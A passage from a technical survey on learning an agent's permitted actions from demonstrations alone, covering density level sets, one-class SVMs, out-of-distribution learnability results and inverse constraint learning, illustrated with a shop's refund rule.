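Singh, Scott and Nowak obtain such a guarantee with a histogram in *Adaptive Hausdorff estimation of density level sets* (2009). They divide the space into equal cells, choosing the cell size from the data, and keep the cells whose average density reaches the level. Their method comes within a slowly growing factor of the best possible rate, (*n* / log *n*)^(−1/(*d* + 2*α*)), where *α* describes how gradually the density moves away from the level on either side of the boundary. When *α* = 1, the exponent is −1/(*d* + 2), the same as for volume.

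So controlling the worst error need not slow convergence, but it requires an assumption about shape. Singh and colleagues rule out level sets with cusps, arbitrarily thin ribbons or arbitrarily small islands, because no finite sample can reveal such features. The guarantee can also hold when the estimate fills in a small forbidden hole inside a permitted region, because each wrongly accepted point is still close to a permitted one.

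Rodríguez-Casal and Saavedra-Nieves (2019), in *Minimax Hausdorff estimation of density level sets*, assume instead that a ball of some fixed radius can roll around the outside of the set and touch every part of its boundary. Their method doesn't need the radius in advance. It separates demonstrations where the density is clearly above the level from those where it is clearly below, and finds the largest radius that keeps the two groups apart. The shop's L fails this assumption because no ball inside the forbidden region can reach the L's corner at 100 dollars and day 7. A region made by rolling a ball would therefore include a sliver of forbidden requests there.

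All these rates describe how the error shrinks as data accumulate, but their constants depend on the unknown density. The shop therefore cannot use them to calculate a maximum error in dollars from its 1,000 approvals when deciding whether to deploy.

### Small regions in high dimensions

A designer can avoid the exponential cost by giving up on the true level set and aiming to do as well as the best region of some simple kind. Scott and Nowak take the smallest region in a class that holds nearly the target share of demonstrations. For a class of VC dimension *V* and a tolerated failure probability *δ*, let

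*φ* = √(32(*V* ln *n* + ln(8/*δ*)) / *n*).

The method searches among regions that hold at least *m* − *φ* of the demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the region it finds is no larger than the smallest region in the class with true mass *m*, and its own true mass is at least *m* − 2*φ*. This guarantee holds for every distribution, which makes the bound loose. For rectangles on the refund chart, the shop would need about 3.3 million approvals to keep the shortfall in mass below 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. But the data needed grows with *V*, not exponentially with the number of features. For ellipsoids in 20 dimensions, *V* is only 230.

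The difficulty then becomes computation. Even finding the smallest ball that holds a given share of a set of points is NP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can solve every case unless P = NP. *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm that needs a number of samples roughly proportional to *d*². It finds a region with the required probability whose volume is within a factor of about exp(√*d*) of that of the best ball with slightly greater coverage, ignoring constants and smaller terms in the exponent. The factor for earlier methods was about exp(*d*/log *d*). The improvement depends on letting the algorithm return an ellipsoid. Here too, requiring a proper learner makes the problem harder, because getting this close with a ball is NP-hard.

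Factors this large can come from small errors in width. In 100 dimensions, a ball that is 10% too wide has almost 14,000 times the volume it should, and an optimiser can still search that extra volume.

A ball also fits badly when features are correlated, as a driver's speed and following distance are. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery*, therefore compare their result with the best ellipsoid. Usefully approximating that ellipsoid's volume is NP-hard if it can be arbitrarily thin, so they limit the ratio of its longest axis to its shortest. Their algorithm trades volume against coverage. In one setting, when the best ellipsoid misses a share *α* of the points, theirs may miss a share proportional to √*α*. For *α* = 1%, that is 10% times a constant. They also give evidence, based on a well-known conjecture in complexity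 theory, that some dependence on the axis ratio is unavoidable.

These guarantees bound coverage, which limits false refusals if future permitted requests resemble the demonstrations, but they do not bound false acceptance. Small volume is only a proxy for low false acceptance. Even the smallest ellipse that contains nearly all of the shop's L must include part of the forbidden corner.

### Dense does not mean acceptable

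So far the target has been the level set, but even a perfect estimate of it could be a poor estimate of the acceptable set *A*. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) acknowledge this gap in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They write that a designer with only unlabelled observations has to assume something about anomalies in advance, commonly that they are not concentrated.

Permitted conduct can be just as rare in the data, like the refund of 2 dollars on day 29. Nearly every careful driver would brake hard for a child in the road, but driving records contain few examples because children seldom run into the road. A designer can partly solve this problem by estimating the density of actions given the situation, because hard braking is common among the recorded responses to a child in the road. The estimate still needs enough records of that situation, which are scarce.

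With many features, density can be highest where there are almost no demonstrations. For example, if 100 independent features each have a standard normal distribution, the density peaks where every feature is exactly average, but nearly all samples lie about 10 units from that point because hardly any are average in every feature. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter, notes that some neural density models can for this reason assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar data than to their training data. One alternative is to accept only cases whose log-density is close to the average for real data.

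The opposite problem is forbidden conduct that is common. Density copes well with isolated mistakes. The one mistaken approval that made the staircase closure include most of the forbidden corner adds only one neighbour here, and the agent needs three. This protection disappears if staff share a bad habit. Suppose they routinely approve refunds of about 150 dollars on day 10, and these make up 1% of approvals. That puts 10 approvals in one small box, about as many as in an ordinary part of the L. More records would only make the agent more confident in the mistake. The mistake cannot be detected from the approvals alone, so the shop has to compare dense regions with its written policy or with the judgement of somebody who does not share the habit.

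### The region depends on the coordinates

Density has a more basic problem even if every common action is permitted and every rare one is forbidden. Let *x* be a car's speed as a fraction of some maximum, and suppose that the demonstrations have density *p*(*x*) = 2*x* between 0 and 1. The demonstrations are denser at higher speeds, and the smallest region that holds half the probability runs from about 0.71 to 1.

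Suppose the designer instead records *y* = *x*², which is roughly proportional to braking distance. The probability that *x* is at most *t* is *t*², so the probability that *y* is at most *t* is the probability that *x* is at most √*t*, which is *t*. That makes *y* uniform, so no region is denser than any other. If the designer records *z* = *x*⁴, the density becomes 1/(2√*z*), which is highest near zero, so the slowest speeds are now the densest, even though the cars and their speeds are the same in all three cases.

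Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this is general. They start from the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, describing a case in different coordinates without losing information should not change the verdict on it. Density violates this principle because an invertible change of coordinates divides the density at each point by the factor by which it stretches volume there. In the speed example, the old density is 2*x* and changing to *y* stretches lengths by 2*x*, so the new density is 1.

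A suitable change of coordinates can therefore produce almost any ranking of cases by density. Le Lan and Dinh stretch one coordinate by *p*(*x*)/*s*(*x*) at each point, where *p*(*x*) is the original density and *s*(*x*) is any continuous score that stays above some positive number. The new density is then exactly *s*(*x*). They also consider requiring the data to follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve in several dimensions. Even then, if there are two or more features, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal case and an abnormal one while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

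Sensors and preprocessing determine the coordinates without anybody considering the effect on density, although, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge, few designers would choose coordinates to sabotage their own system. If the shop's software stores the logarithm of each amount, the density at 150 dollars rises 75-fold relative to the density at 2 dollars. Text has a similar problem, because its probabilities depend on how a system divides it into units.

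The support is an exception, since a continuous, invertible change of coordinates with a continuous inverse maps the support of the original data to the support of the transformed data. Le Lan and Dinh point out, however, that a little random noise in the measurements can make the density positive everywhere, in which case the support excludes nothing.

### Choosing and defending a reference

The usual reply is that a density is always relative to a reference measure. "Probability per dollar-day" treats every dollar-day as equal. A designer can make the reference explicit by choosing a reference density *r*(*x*) and accepting cases where *p*(*x*)/*r*(*x*) is high. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. For example, a reference that is uniform in speed has density 1/(2√*y*) in terms of *y*. The demonstrations have density 1 in *y*, so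 the ratio is 2√*y*, which equals 2*x*, as before. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) calls the choice of a reference and the choice of a representation "largely equivalent".

Using a reference restores the dense region, but the designer must now justify making that reference uniform in speed rather than in braking distance. Le Lan and Dinh describe the reference as an explicit guess about how anomalies are distributed. Steinwart and colleagues note that many popular methods make this guess implicitly by assuming a uniform reference. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) avoids this choice with a score based on how the model's log-likelihood changes with its parameters, which does not depend on the coordinates. The score still measures how unusual a case is for the model, so the designer must still argue that unusual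 cases are forbidden.

An explicit reference also lets the designer test the boundary. Steinwart and colleagues know of no method that estimates the volume error from test demonstrations with guaranteed accuracy, and they strongly believe that none can exist. They instead treat demonstrations as one class and random draws from the reference as the other. The designer can then measure the share of demonstrations that fall outside the boundary and the share of reference draws that fall inside it. The one-class support vector machine fits a boundary without these artificial examples.

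The reference can also settle the level, which Rigollet and Vert call critical but leave outside their analysis. Suppose that 1% of requests are forbidden and that the two errors cost 150 and 10 dollars, as before. If forbidden requests follow the reference, the shop minimises its expected cost by approving when

*p*(*x*)/*r*(*x*) > (0.01 × 150) / (0.99 × 10), or about 0.15.

With a reference that is uniform over the chart, this gives two neighbours in the 40-dollar-day box. But suppose that half of all forbidden requests are for between 180 and 200 dollars, because fraudsters ask for large amounts. The reference density there is then five times the uniform one, and the agent should require six neighbours. The approvals are the same in both cases, so the shop has to choose between two neighbours and six using what it knows about fraud.

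## Fitting a one-class classifier and stating what it assumes about the forbidden side

A density estimate describes how common requests are everywhere on the chart, but the shop only needs to know where to stop approving them. A one-class classifier, which learns from examples of a single class, fits that boundary directly. Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999) introduced the best-known version, the one-class support vector machine (SVM), in the technical report *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*. They wanted a simple region that a new point from the same distribution would fall outside with at most a chosen probability *ν* (nu).

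### The one-class support vector machine

The method compares cases with a kernel, a function that measures similarity. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

*k*(*x*, *x*′) = exp(−‖*x* − *x*′‖² / 2*σ*²),

which is 1 for identical cases and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The kernel width *σ* sets how far apart two cases can be and still count as similar. The shop must also decide how many dollars are worth a day. Suppose it treats 10 dollars as equal to 1 day and sets *σ* to 1. An approved refund of 100 dollars on day 15 then has a similarity of 0.88 to a request for 105 dollars on the same day, and of about 10⁻¹⁴ to a request for 180 dollars.

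Behind the kernel is a map Φ into a space with many more dimensions, where *k*(*x*, *x*′) is the inner product of Φ(*x*) and Φ(*x*′). Every case has a similarity of 1 to itself, so every case lands at distance 1 from the origin of this space. The one-class SVM looks for a plane with the origin on one side and nearly all the demonstrations on the other. For demonstrations *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, it minimises

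½‖*w*‖² − *ρ* + (1/*νn*) × the sum of all *ξ*ᵢ,

subject to ⟨*w*, Φ(*x*ᵢ)⟩ ≥ *ρ* − *ξ*ᵢ and *ξ*ᵢ ≥ 0 for every *i*.

Here *w* is the direction of the plane, *ρ* is the score a case must reach, and *ξ*ᵢ is the amount by which demonstration *i* falls short. The first two terms push the plane away from the origin, and the third charges for every demonstration left on the wrong side. The solution gives each demonstration a weight *a*ᵢ between 0 and 1/(*νn*), with all the weights adding up to 1. The decision function is

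*f*(*x*) = the sum of all *a*ᵢ*k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ), minus *ρ*,

and the agent approves a request when *f*(*x*) is at least 0.

A request's score is therefore a weighted average of its similarities to past approvals. A request unlike any of them scores almost 0 and falls near the origin, so the agent refuses it. The origin takes the place of the missing forbidden examples. This assumes that forbidden cases resemble none of the past approvals.

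### What *ν* and the kernel width control

The effect of *ν* follows from the limits on the weights. A demonstration strictly outside the region always has the maximum weight, 1/(*νn*). Since the weights add up to 1, there can be at most *νn* such demonstrations. At least *νn* demonstrations, called support vectors, must have nonzero weight, because none can have more than the maximum. With 1,000 approvals and *ν* = 0.05, the agent refuses at most 50 of the approvals it learned from, and at least 50 of the 1,000 determine the boundary. As the data grow, the share of demonstrations outside the region and the share that are support vectors both converge to *ν*, provided that the distribution has a density and the kernel is smooth enough, as the Gaussian kernel is.

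At *ν* = 1 every weight is 1/*n*, and the score is the same as a kernel density estimate. A small *ν* leaves most weights at zero, so the agent can check a new request against a few dozen approvals rather than all 1,000.

The kernel width *σ* controls the shape of the accepted region. If *σ* is a few cents, the region shrinks to a small patch around each approval, and the agent refuses almost everything new. If *σ* is much larger than the chart, the kernel is close to 1 − ‖*x* − *x*′‖²/2*σ*², and the score depends only on the distance from the weighted average of the approvals. The region is then roughly a disc, which can't follow the shop's L any better than an ellipse can.

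### Spheres and neural networks

Support vector data description (SVDD), by David Tax and Robert Duin, finds the smallest sphere that holds most of the demonstrations in the same space. The Gaussian kernel puts every case at distance 1 from the origin, so the squared distance from a case *x* to the centre *c* is 1 − 2⟨*c*, Φ(*x*)⟩ + ‖*c*‖². A case is therefore close to the centre when its inner product with *c* is large, and with this kernel SVDD and the one-class SVM are equivalent.

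Deep SVDD, which Lukas Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the fixed kernel with a neural network, which helps with images and other data for which raw distances mean little. The simplest version trains the network to reduce the average squared distance between its outputs and a fixed centre, with a penalty on large weights. This objective permits a useless solution in which the network maps every input to the centre. The training error is then zero, but an agent that relied on the network would approve everything.

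Designers rule out the obvious ways of reaching that solution, for example by removing the constant terms from the network's layers. A milder form of the problem is harder to prevent. Approved refunds vary widely in amount and date, so a network can bring them closer together by ignoring amount and date, the features that distinguish a forbidden refund.

### What the guarantees cover

Schölkopf, Platt and colleagues (2001), in the journal version of *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, proved a bound on how often the classifier refuses new points from the distribution that produced the demonstrations. The bound applies to a region slightly larger than the one the classifier learned, which the designer gets by lowering the threshold *ρ* by some margin. It holds with high probability over the sample, falls with more data, and rises with the total shortfall of the demonstrations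 that missed the threshold. A wider margin also lowers the bound, but it lets in more cases of every kind.

A second result, from *Consistency and Convergence Rates of One-Class SVMs and Related Algorithms* (Vert and Vert, 2006), describes what the classifier converges to. The paper studies an equivalent form of the method in which a constant *λ*, the penalty on complicated functions, replaces *ν*. *λ* stays fixed while the kernel width shrinks as data accumulate, slowly enough that the number of demonstrations within each kernel's width keeps growing. The score then converges to the density of the demonstrations divided by 2*λ*, capped at 1. The classifier therefore learns the density only where it is below 2*λ*, which is enough to recover any level set below that value.

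Convergence can be slow. For a fairly regular density and *d* features, Vert and Vert's bound on the squared error falls roughly as *n*^(−2/(4+3*d*)), where *n* is the number of training examples. Halving the bound takes 32 times as much data with 2 features and over 4 billion times as much with 20.

All of these results depend only on how permitted cases are distributed. Suppose the agent's region runs slightly past the true limit and includes 105 dollars on day 15. Two shops with the same approvals get the same boundary, and *ν*, the bound on refusals and the consistency result apply equally to both. In the first shop, every forbidden request is for 200 dollars on day 30, and the agent accepts none of them. In the second, every forbidden request is for 105 dollars on day 15, and the agent accepts them all. More data would eventually move the boundary below 105 dollars, but fraudsters could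 then ask for a smaller amount that is still over the limit, such as 101 dollars.

### Calibration with few samples

Even the coverage of permitted cases can be hard to get right. A designer who wants the smallest region that holds 95% of permitted cases would naturally set *ν* to 0.05. Thomas, Feuillard and Gramfort (2015) tested this in *Calibration of One-Class SVM for MV set estimation* (MV means minimum volume). They drew 1,000 points from two round clusters in two dimensions and tried a range of kernel widths. No width gave a good approximation of the true region, even when they chose the width by comparing each result with that region, which a real designer would not know.

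Their remedy sets the shape of the boundary separately from its level. They train the classifier on 80% of the data with *ν* = 0.4, so that many more demonstrations influence the score. They then move the threshold until the region contains 95% of the remaining 20%, and average the results over several random splits. Over a wide range of widths, this beat the standard method at its best width. It also seemed more robust when they replaced 5% of the data with stray points. On 500 points, it did about as well as a thresholded density estimate with 2 or 3 features and clearly better with 4 to 8.

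The shop could use this remedy with its 1,000 approvals. But it corrects only the share of permitted requests that the agent accepts, because the held-out points are all approvals.

Thomas and colleagues choose the kernel width by looking for the smallest regions that hold between 91% and 99% of the data. They estimate each region's volume by scattering 10,000 random points over a box around the data and counting how many land inside the region. This stops working as features are added, because too few points land inside. If the region is a ball that just fits in the box, about 25 of the 10,000 points land in it with 10 features, but with 20 features only about one point in 40 million does. Thomas and colleagues therefore advise limiting such measures to about 10 features, and a designer with more has to choose the width on weaker evidence.

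### Inventing the other class

The random points can also serve as artificial forbidden examples, and an ordinary two-class method can then fit the boundary. Steinwart and colleagues work out what boundary this produces. Suppose that a share *s* of the training set consists of demonstrations and the rest are artificial cases from a reference distribution. Let *h*(*x*) be the density of demonstrations relative to that reference. A training case at *x* is then a demonstration with probability

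*sh*(*x*) / (*sh*(*x*) + 1 − *s*).

This is more than half exactly when *h*(*x*) is greater than (1 − *s*)/*s*, so the best possible classifier accepts exactly the cases above that level. The designer's choice of where to put the artificial cases and how many to use therefore determines the boundary that training will approach.

If the shop scatters artificial refunds evenly over the chart, many of them land in the late, expensive corner, and the agent learns to refuse such requests. An engineer who thinks of fraud as absurdly large claims might instead generate refunds between 200 and 1,000 dollars. The rule "approve anything up to 200 dollars" separates these perfectly from the approvals, but it also accepts a 180-dollar refund on day 25. Steinwart and colleagues warn that their justification for artificial examples holds only for a suitable sampling plan, and that other plans may perform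 badly.

They also tried the approach on security data, using 16 months of network traffic from one computer, summarised hourly in 12 features. An SVM trained against uniform random points had a lower error than a one-class SVM at nearly every level they tested. They point out that this comparison may be unfair to the one-class SVM because it does not use a reference. The error also measures how well each method separates real traffic from random points, and random points are unlikely to look much like an intrusion.

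Steinwart and colleagues call the resulting gap the model error. A detector can be almost perfect at telling the data from the reference and still be poor at telling normal traffic from attacks. The gap comes from a wrong guess about what attacks look like, so collecting more unlabelled traffic doesn't close it.

### When a learner can recognise forbidden cases without examples

If a guess about forbidden cases is unavoidable, we can ask how weak it can be. Theorists study this question as the learnability of out-of-distribution detection. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a learner that is trained on samples from one distribution and tested on a mixture of that distribution and an unseen one. In the shop, the first distribution is the permitted requests and the unseen one is the forbidden requests. The problem is learnable if,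 as the sample grows, the learner's expected error approaches that of the best rule in its class, at a rate that holds for every pair of distributions under consideration.

If any pair is possible, the problem is learnable only if the class offers no real choice between accepting and refusing, because acceptable and forbidden cases can overlap. Suppose some requests for 90 dollars on day 19 are fraudulent, but the two recorded numbers don't distinguish them from legitimate ones. Whether to approve requests for 90 dollars on day 19 then depends on how many of them are fraudulent, and the approvals contain no information about that.

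Fang and colleagues express this as an equation that any learnable problem must satisfy. The lowest achievable error on the mixture has to equal the weighted sum of the lowest achievable errors on permitted and forbidden cases taken separately. A rule that approves everything makes no errors on permitted cases, and one that refuses everything makes none on forbidden cases, so the sum is zero if the class contains both rules. But when the two distributions overlap, every rule makes some errors on the mixture, so the equation fails.

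Even without overlap, learning fails for a class of rules with finite VC dimension if every case is refused by at least one rule and the rules can accept infinitely many cases. Typical neural networks with continuous inputs meet these conditions. Fang and colleagues prove similar results for the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random permitted case scores higher than a random forbidden one, so switching to a measure that needs no threshold doesn't avoid the problem.

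They also find that learning is possible in some situations, such as when the set of possible cases is finite and the class contains almost every conceivable rule. If the shop records amounts in whole cents and time in whole days, there are 620,031 possible requests, and the agent could simply approve those that staff have approved before. With 20 such features, there would be far too many possible cases for this to be useful.

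A more practical condition assumes that permitted and forbidden cases together cover the space fairly evenly. In an equal mixture of the two, the density relative to a known reference distribution must stay between fixed positive limits. A region with no demonstrations must then contain forbidden cases, and forbidden cases cannot be concentrated in a tiny region. The problem is learnable if a class of rules with limited flexibility contains a perfect rule for every such pair of permitted and forbidden distributions. Choosing the reference then means making a factual assumption about fraud that the approvals cannot confirm.

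### Which assumptions are enough

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish two kinds of learnability. In uniform learnability, the shop can calculate in advance how many approvals will suffice for the error and risk of failure it will tolerate, and that number works for every pair of distributions under consideration. In non-uniform learnability, the learner itself determines when it has enough approvals. It always stops eventually and then meets the same tolerance, but nobody can calculate beforehand how many approvals it will need.

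It may seem odd that a learner with only permitted examples could know when to stop. Garov and Chaudhuri's answer starts from what they call the maximal zero OOD risk procedure. For demonstrations *S*, it accepts

*B*(*S*) = the intersection of the complements of supp(*D*_out), over all pairs (*D*_in, *D*_out) with *S* ⊆ supp(*D*_in).

Here *D*_in is the permitted distribution, *D*_out is the forbidden one, and supp means support. The learner considers every pair of distributions that could have produced the demonstrations and accepts a case only if it lies outside the forbidden support under every such pair. Since the true pair is among them, false acceptances have probability zero. The shop can measure the remaining errors, false refusals, on held-out approvals and keep collecting data until they are rare enough.

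The procedure resembles the closure, but the assumption now concerns both distributions. Whether the accepted region ever becomes large enough to be useful depends on that assumption, as Garov and Chaudhuri's results show:

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| The supports are disjoint | No | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance *τ* apart | Yes | Yes, if the permitted support has a known maximum width |
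| The supports are disjoint and one of the densities is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the permitted support has a known maximum width |
| The supports are disjoint and the permitted one is convex | No, with two or more features | No, with two or more features |
| As in the row above, and permitted cases have a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum width |

If we assume only that the permitted and forbidden distributions have disjoint supports, a forbidden case can lie arbitrarily close to a permitted one. The learner must then refuse nearly everything new or risk accepting many forbidden cases. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a share *α* of all cases is forbidden, no learner can guarantee an expected error below *α*(1 − *α*) for every pair of distributions with disjoint supports. When *α* = 1%, this bound is 0.99%, just below the 1% error of an agent that approves everything. Their proof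 uses a class of rules that each accept every number between 0 and 1 except one. This class has VC dimension 1, so the result disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that finite VC dimension is enough for learning when the class contains a perfect rule.

If the gap *τ* is known, the learner can accept everything within *τ* of a demonstration, because none of it can be forbidden. A finite number of balls of radius *τ* covers any permitted region of limited width, which gives a sample size in advance. But covering a cube that is 10*τ* wide in each of 20 features takes at least 4 × 10²¹ balls. The refund rule also has no useful gap, because a refund of 100 dollars on day 15 is permitted and one of 100.01 dollars is not.

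A smoothness assumption can replace the gap. Garov and Chaudhuri require Hölder continuity, which in its simplest form means that a density changes by at most *C* per unit of distance. If the density of permitted cases is smooth in this sense, it must fall to zero at any forbidden case, so a point where it equals *v* lies at least *v*/*C* from all forbidden cases. The learner can therefore accept regions where the estimated density is high enough, and under this assumption the density method of the previous section does limit false acceptance. If the density of forbidden cases is smooth instead, it can rise only gradually from zero at each demonstration, so small balls around the demonstrations contain few forbidden cases.

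The shop would struggle to defend either version. A strict rule tends to produce a sharp drop in the density of permitted requests, especially if customers learn the limit and ask for exactly 100 dollars. A fraudster who always asks for the same amount on the same day produces a forbidden distribution with no smooth density, so the second version fails against an optimiser.

If the permitted region is convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points, the learner can safely accept the convex hull of the demonstrations. This works uniformly with one feature. With more features, it fails when permitted cases lie almost entirely on a circle, as it did under the half-plane assumption. Requiring permitted cases to have a density rules this out, because the edge of a convex region has no volume. The learner then succeeds eventually, but the sample size it needs still can't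 be known in advance, because nearly all the cases could lie in a very thin ring just inside the edge.

The shop's L is not convex, so its convex hull includes half of the forbidden corner. As with the rectangle assumption, we can't detect the mistake from the approvals.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do better in practice than the theory implies because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear gap between the two classes. Image benchmarks often pair very different kinds of picture, but one well-known family of detectors failed even on such pairs.

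### Why generative models preferred unfamiliar images

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns the distribution of its training data, and some can calculate a density for any input. Christopher Bishop suggested in 1994 that a system could use such densities to detect unfamiliar inputs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested the idea in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model, Glow, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then gave it photographs of house numbers from another set, SVHN.

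The model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on the house numbers, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a difference of 1.075 bits per number means the model typically gave a house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a new photograph. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing (FashionMNIST) likewise averaged 2.958 bits on new clothing and 1.833 on handwritten digits (MNIST). Two other kinds of model also gave the unfamiliar images higher likelihoods. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods than new house numbers.

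Glow calculates a density by transforming an image into a simpler form and correcting for how much the transformation stretches volume. Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected that this correction caused the effect, since it accounted for the higher density of the house-number images. However, models that apply the same correction to every image showed the same effect. In their analysis of these models, they attribute the effect to the position and variance of the two datasets and the curvature of the model's log-density.

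A normal distribution illustrates how variance can have this effect. Suppose a model fits its training data perfectly with a normal distribution of variance *s*² in each of *d* independent features. Data with the same mean but a smaller variance *v* will have a higher log-density than the training data, on average by *d*(1 − *v*/*s*²)/2. If *v* is a quarter of *s*² and *d* is 3,072, the difference is 1,152 in natural logarithms. As described in the previous section, the density peaks where hardly any training examples lie.

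The remedy mentioned there is to accept only inputs whose log-density is close to the average. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) applies it to small batches of inputs, but this test can also fail. For a Glow model trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, the likelihoods of CIFAR images were even closer to the expected value than those of new faces, so any threshold that rejected the CIFAR images would have rejected the faces too. Two other kinds of model separated the sets better, which indicates that the result depends on the model as well as the data.

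Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath offered a different explanation in 2021. According to Fang and colleagues, the three found it implausible that the relevant unfamiliar data lie where the true distribution has high density, and argued that very small errors in the estimated density are enough to cause the failure. Their explanation seems right for the house numbers, since a true distribution of animal and vehicle photographs should give them almost no probability. Better models would not necessarily make density a reliable guide, though, because even a perfect density depends on the choice of coordinates.

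Garov and Chaudhuri reported in 2025 that detectors worked reasonably well on standard benchmarks, although density models often did worse than classifier-based methods and could take more resources to train. The classifier-based methods train a network to sort familiar cases into classes and treat low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar case. They don't transfer directly to the refund agent, which has only one class. A standard network with a single class gives that class a probability of 1 for every input, so the shop would first have to divide its approvals into several classes, such as damaged goods and wrong sizes.

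Distance methods need no such labels. They compare a case with the nearest demonstrations, often in a neural network's internal representation, much like the rule that accepts small balls around the demonstrations. Fang and colleagues show that a nearest-neighbour detector is consistent when forbidden cases keep a minimum distance from permitted ones and the space of cases is bounded and closed. Methods trained on real examples of unfamiliar data do much better than those trained without them, but Fang and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that a designer will have them.

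Fang and colleagues describe the theory as an open question for unfamiliar cases that closely resemble familiar ones. The refund agent faces such a case whenever a customer asks for 105 dollars on day 15. A detector's good score at telling animals from house numbers is little evidence that it would refuse that request.

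## Inferring limits from what demonstrators avoided

The methods so far learn only from what demonstrators did, but a designer who also knows what they wanted can learn from what they avoided. Suppose the shop records the amount each customer asks for, and staff always pay as much of it as the rule allows. A customer asks for 105 dollars on day 15 and an employee pays 100. The employee would have paid more if the rule allowed it, so the rule must forbid any refund above 100 and up to 105 dollars on that day. A one-class classifier could easily get this wrong, but the designer can infer it from one record, without anyone having to pay a forbidden refund.

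In inverse constraint learning, the learner takes the demonstrator's goal as known and looks for limits that would explain their choices. If it is wrong about the goal, it can infer the wrong limits. For example, an employee trying to save the shop money might pay 100 dollars when the rule allows 150, and a learner that doesn't account for that goal could conclude that the limit is 100.

Most of the research concerns robots and vehicles, which act over many steps. The full sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. When a demonstrator passes up a better trajectory, the learner can infer that some part of it was forbidden, but not which part.

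### Treating cheaper routes as forbidden

*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) assumes that the learner knows the cost the demonstrator was minimising, such as distance, as well as the start, the goal and what the machine can physically do. The learner first generates trajectories with a lower cost than the demonstration. It picks a random direction in the space of control sequences, moves a random distance that keeps the cost below the demonstrator's, and repeats. A simulator turns each control sequence into a trajectory. If the demonstration had the lowest cost of any permitted trajectory, every trajectory with a lower cost must break the unknown rule somewhere.

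The learner then searches a family of possible forbidden regions, such as boxes, for those that contain no state from any demonstration and at least one state from each trajectory that scores better on the task objective.

For example, suppose a warehouse robot can reach a shelf by a 20-metre route through aisles A and B or a 30-metre route through aisle C, and each aisle is either permitted or forbidden as a whole. The demonstrator takes C, so at least one of A and B must be forbidden. On another task the demonstrator drives through A, so B must be forbidden.

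Usually many candidate forbidden regions fit the demonstrations. Chou and colleagues count a state as guaranteed safe if every remaining candidate permits it, and as guaranteed unsafe if every remaining candidate forbids it. The guaranteed safe states are the closure again, except that the trajectories demonstrators avoided have ruled out more candidates. To test a state, the learner requires it to be forbidden and checks whether any candidate still fits. If none does, the state is guaranteed safe. Requiring the state to be permitted instead identifies the guaranteed unsafe states, and the rest remain undecided.

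Every state marked safe or unsafe is marked correctly if the family of candidate regions contains the true forbidden region, the demonstrations are safe, and the trajectories that score better on the task objective than the demonstrations are in fact forbidden. A richer family than necessary leaves more states undecided but introduces no errors.

The guarantee fails if the family is too simple. In one test, the true forbidden region was U-shaped and took three boxes to describe. After two demonstrations, two boxes still fitted the data, and the learner marked some permitted states as unsafe. The third demonstration forced it to add a third box, which removed the error. But the data can't show that the learner has enough boxes, because the demonstrations may never have come near some part of the forbidden region. The designer has to get an upper limit on the number of boxes from another source.

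*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), an earlier paper by the same researchers, divided the space into a grid and needed no such family. But its method could guarantee safety only for cells that a demonstration had visited, and it scaled poorly to constraints with many dimensions.

### One limit shared by many tasks

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) replaces the search over regions with a game that can use neural networks. A policy *π* is a rule for choosing actions, and *J*(*π*, *f*) is the average total of a quantity *f* over a task when following *π*. Let *π*_E be the demonstrator's policy and *c* a candidate constraint, which assigns a cost to each state and action.

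Two algorithms take turns. The first finds the policy *π* that earns the most reward while costing no more than the demonstrator's policy under the current *c*. The second chooses a new *c* that makes

*J*(*π*, *c*) − *J*(*π*_E, *c*)

as large as possible, averaged over the policies found so far. The new constraint therefore puts its costs on rewarding behaviour that the demonstrator passed up.

Kim and colleagues prove that if the class of constraints contains the true one, at least one of the constraints learned over the rounds gives a policy that earns at least as much reward as the demonstrator. That policy's expected violation of the true constraint exceeds the demonstrator's by an amount that shrinks as the rounds continue. This bounds expected violations on the task, not false acceptances at particular states, so the learned constraint may be badly wrong in states the policy does not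 visit. The bound is also relative to the demonstrator, so if the demonstrator breaks the rule on one trip in a hundred, the learner may too.

With a single task, the second algorithm can do well by penalising everything the demonstrator did not do. The resulting constraint works for that task but forbids far too much on the next one. Kim and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different rewards and require one constraint to fit them all. For example, a warehouse robot that has to reach shelves in different places will go through more of the aisles, which the constraint must then allow.

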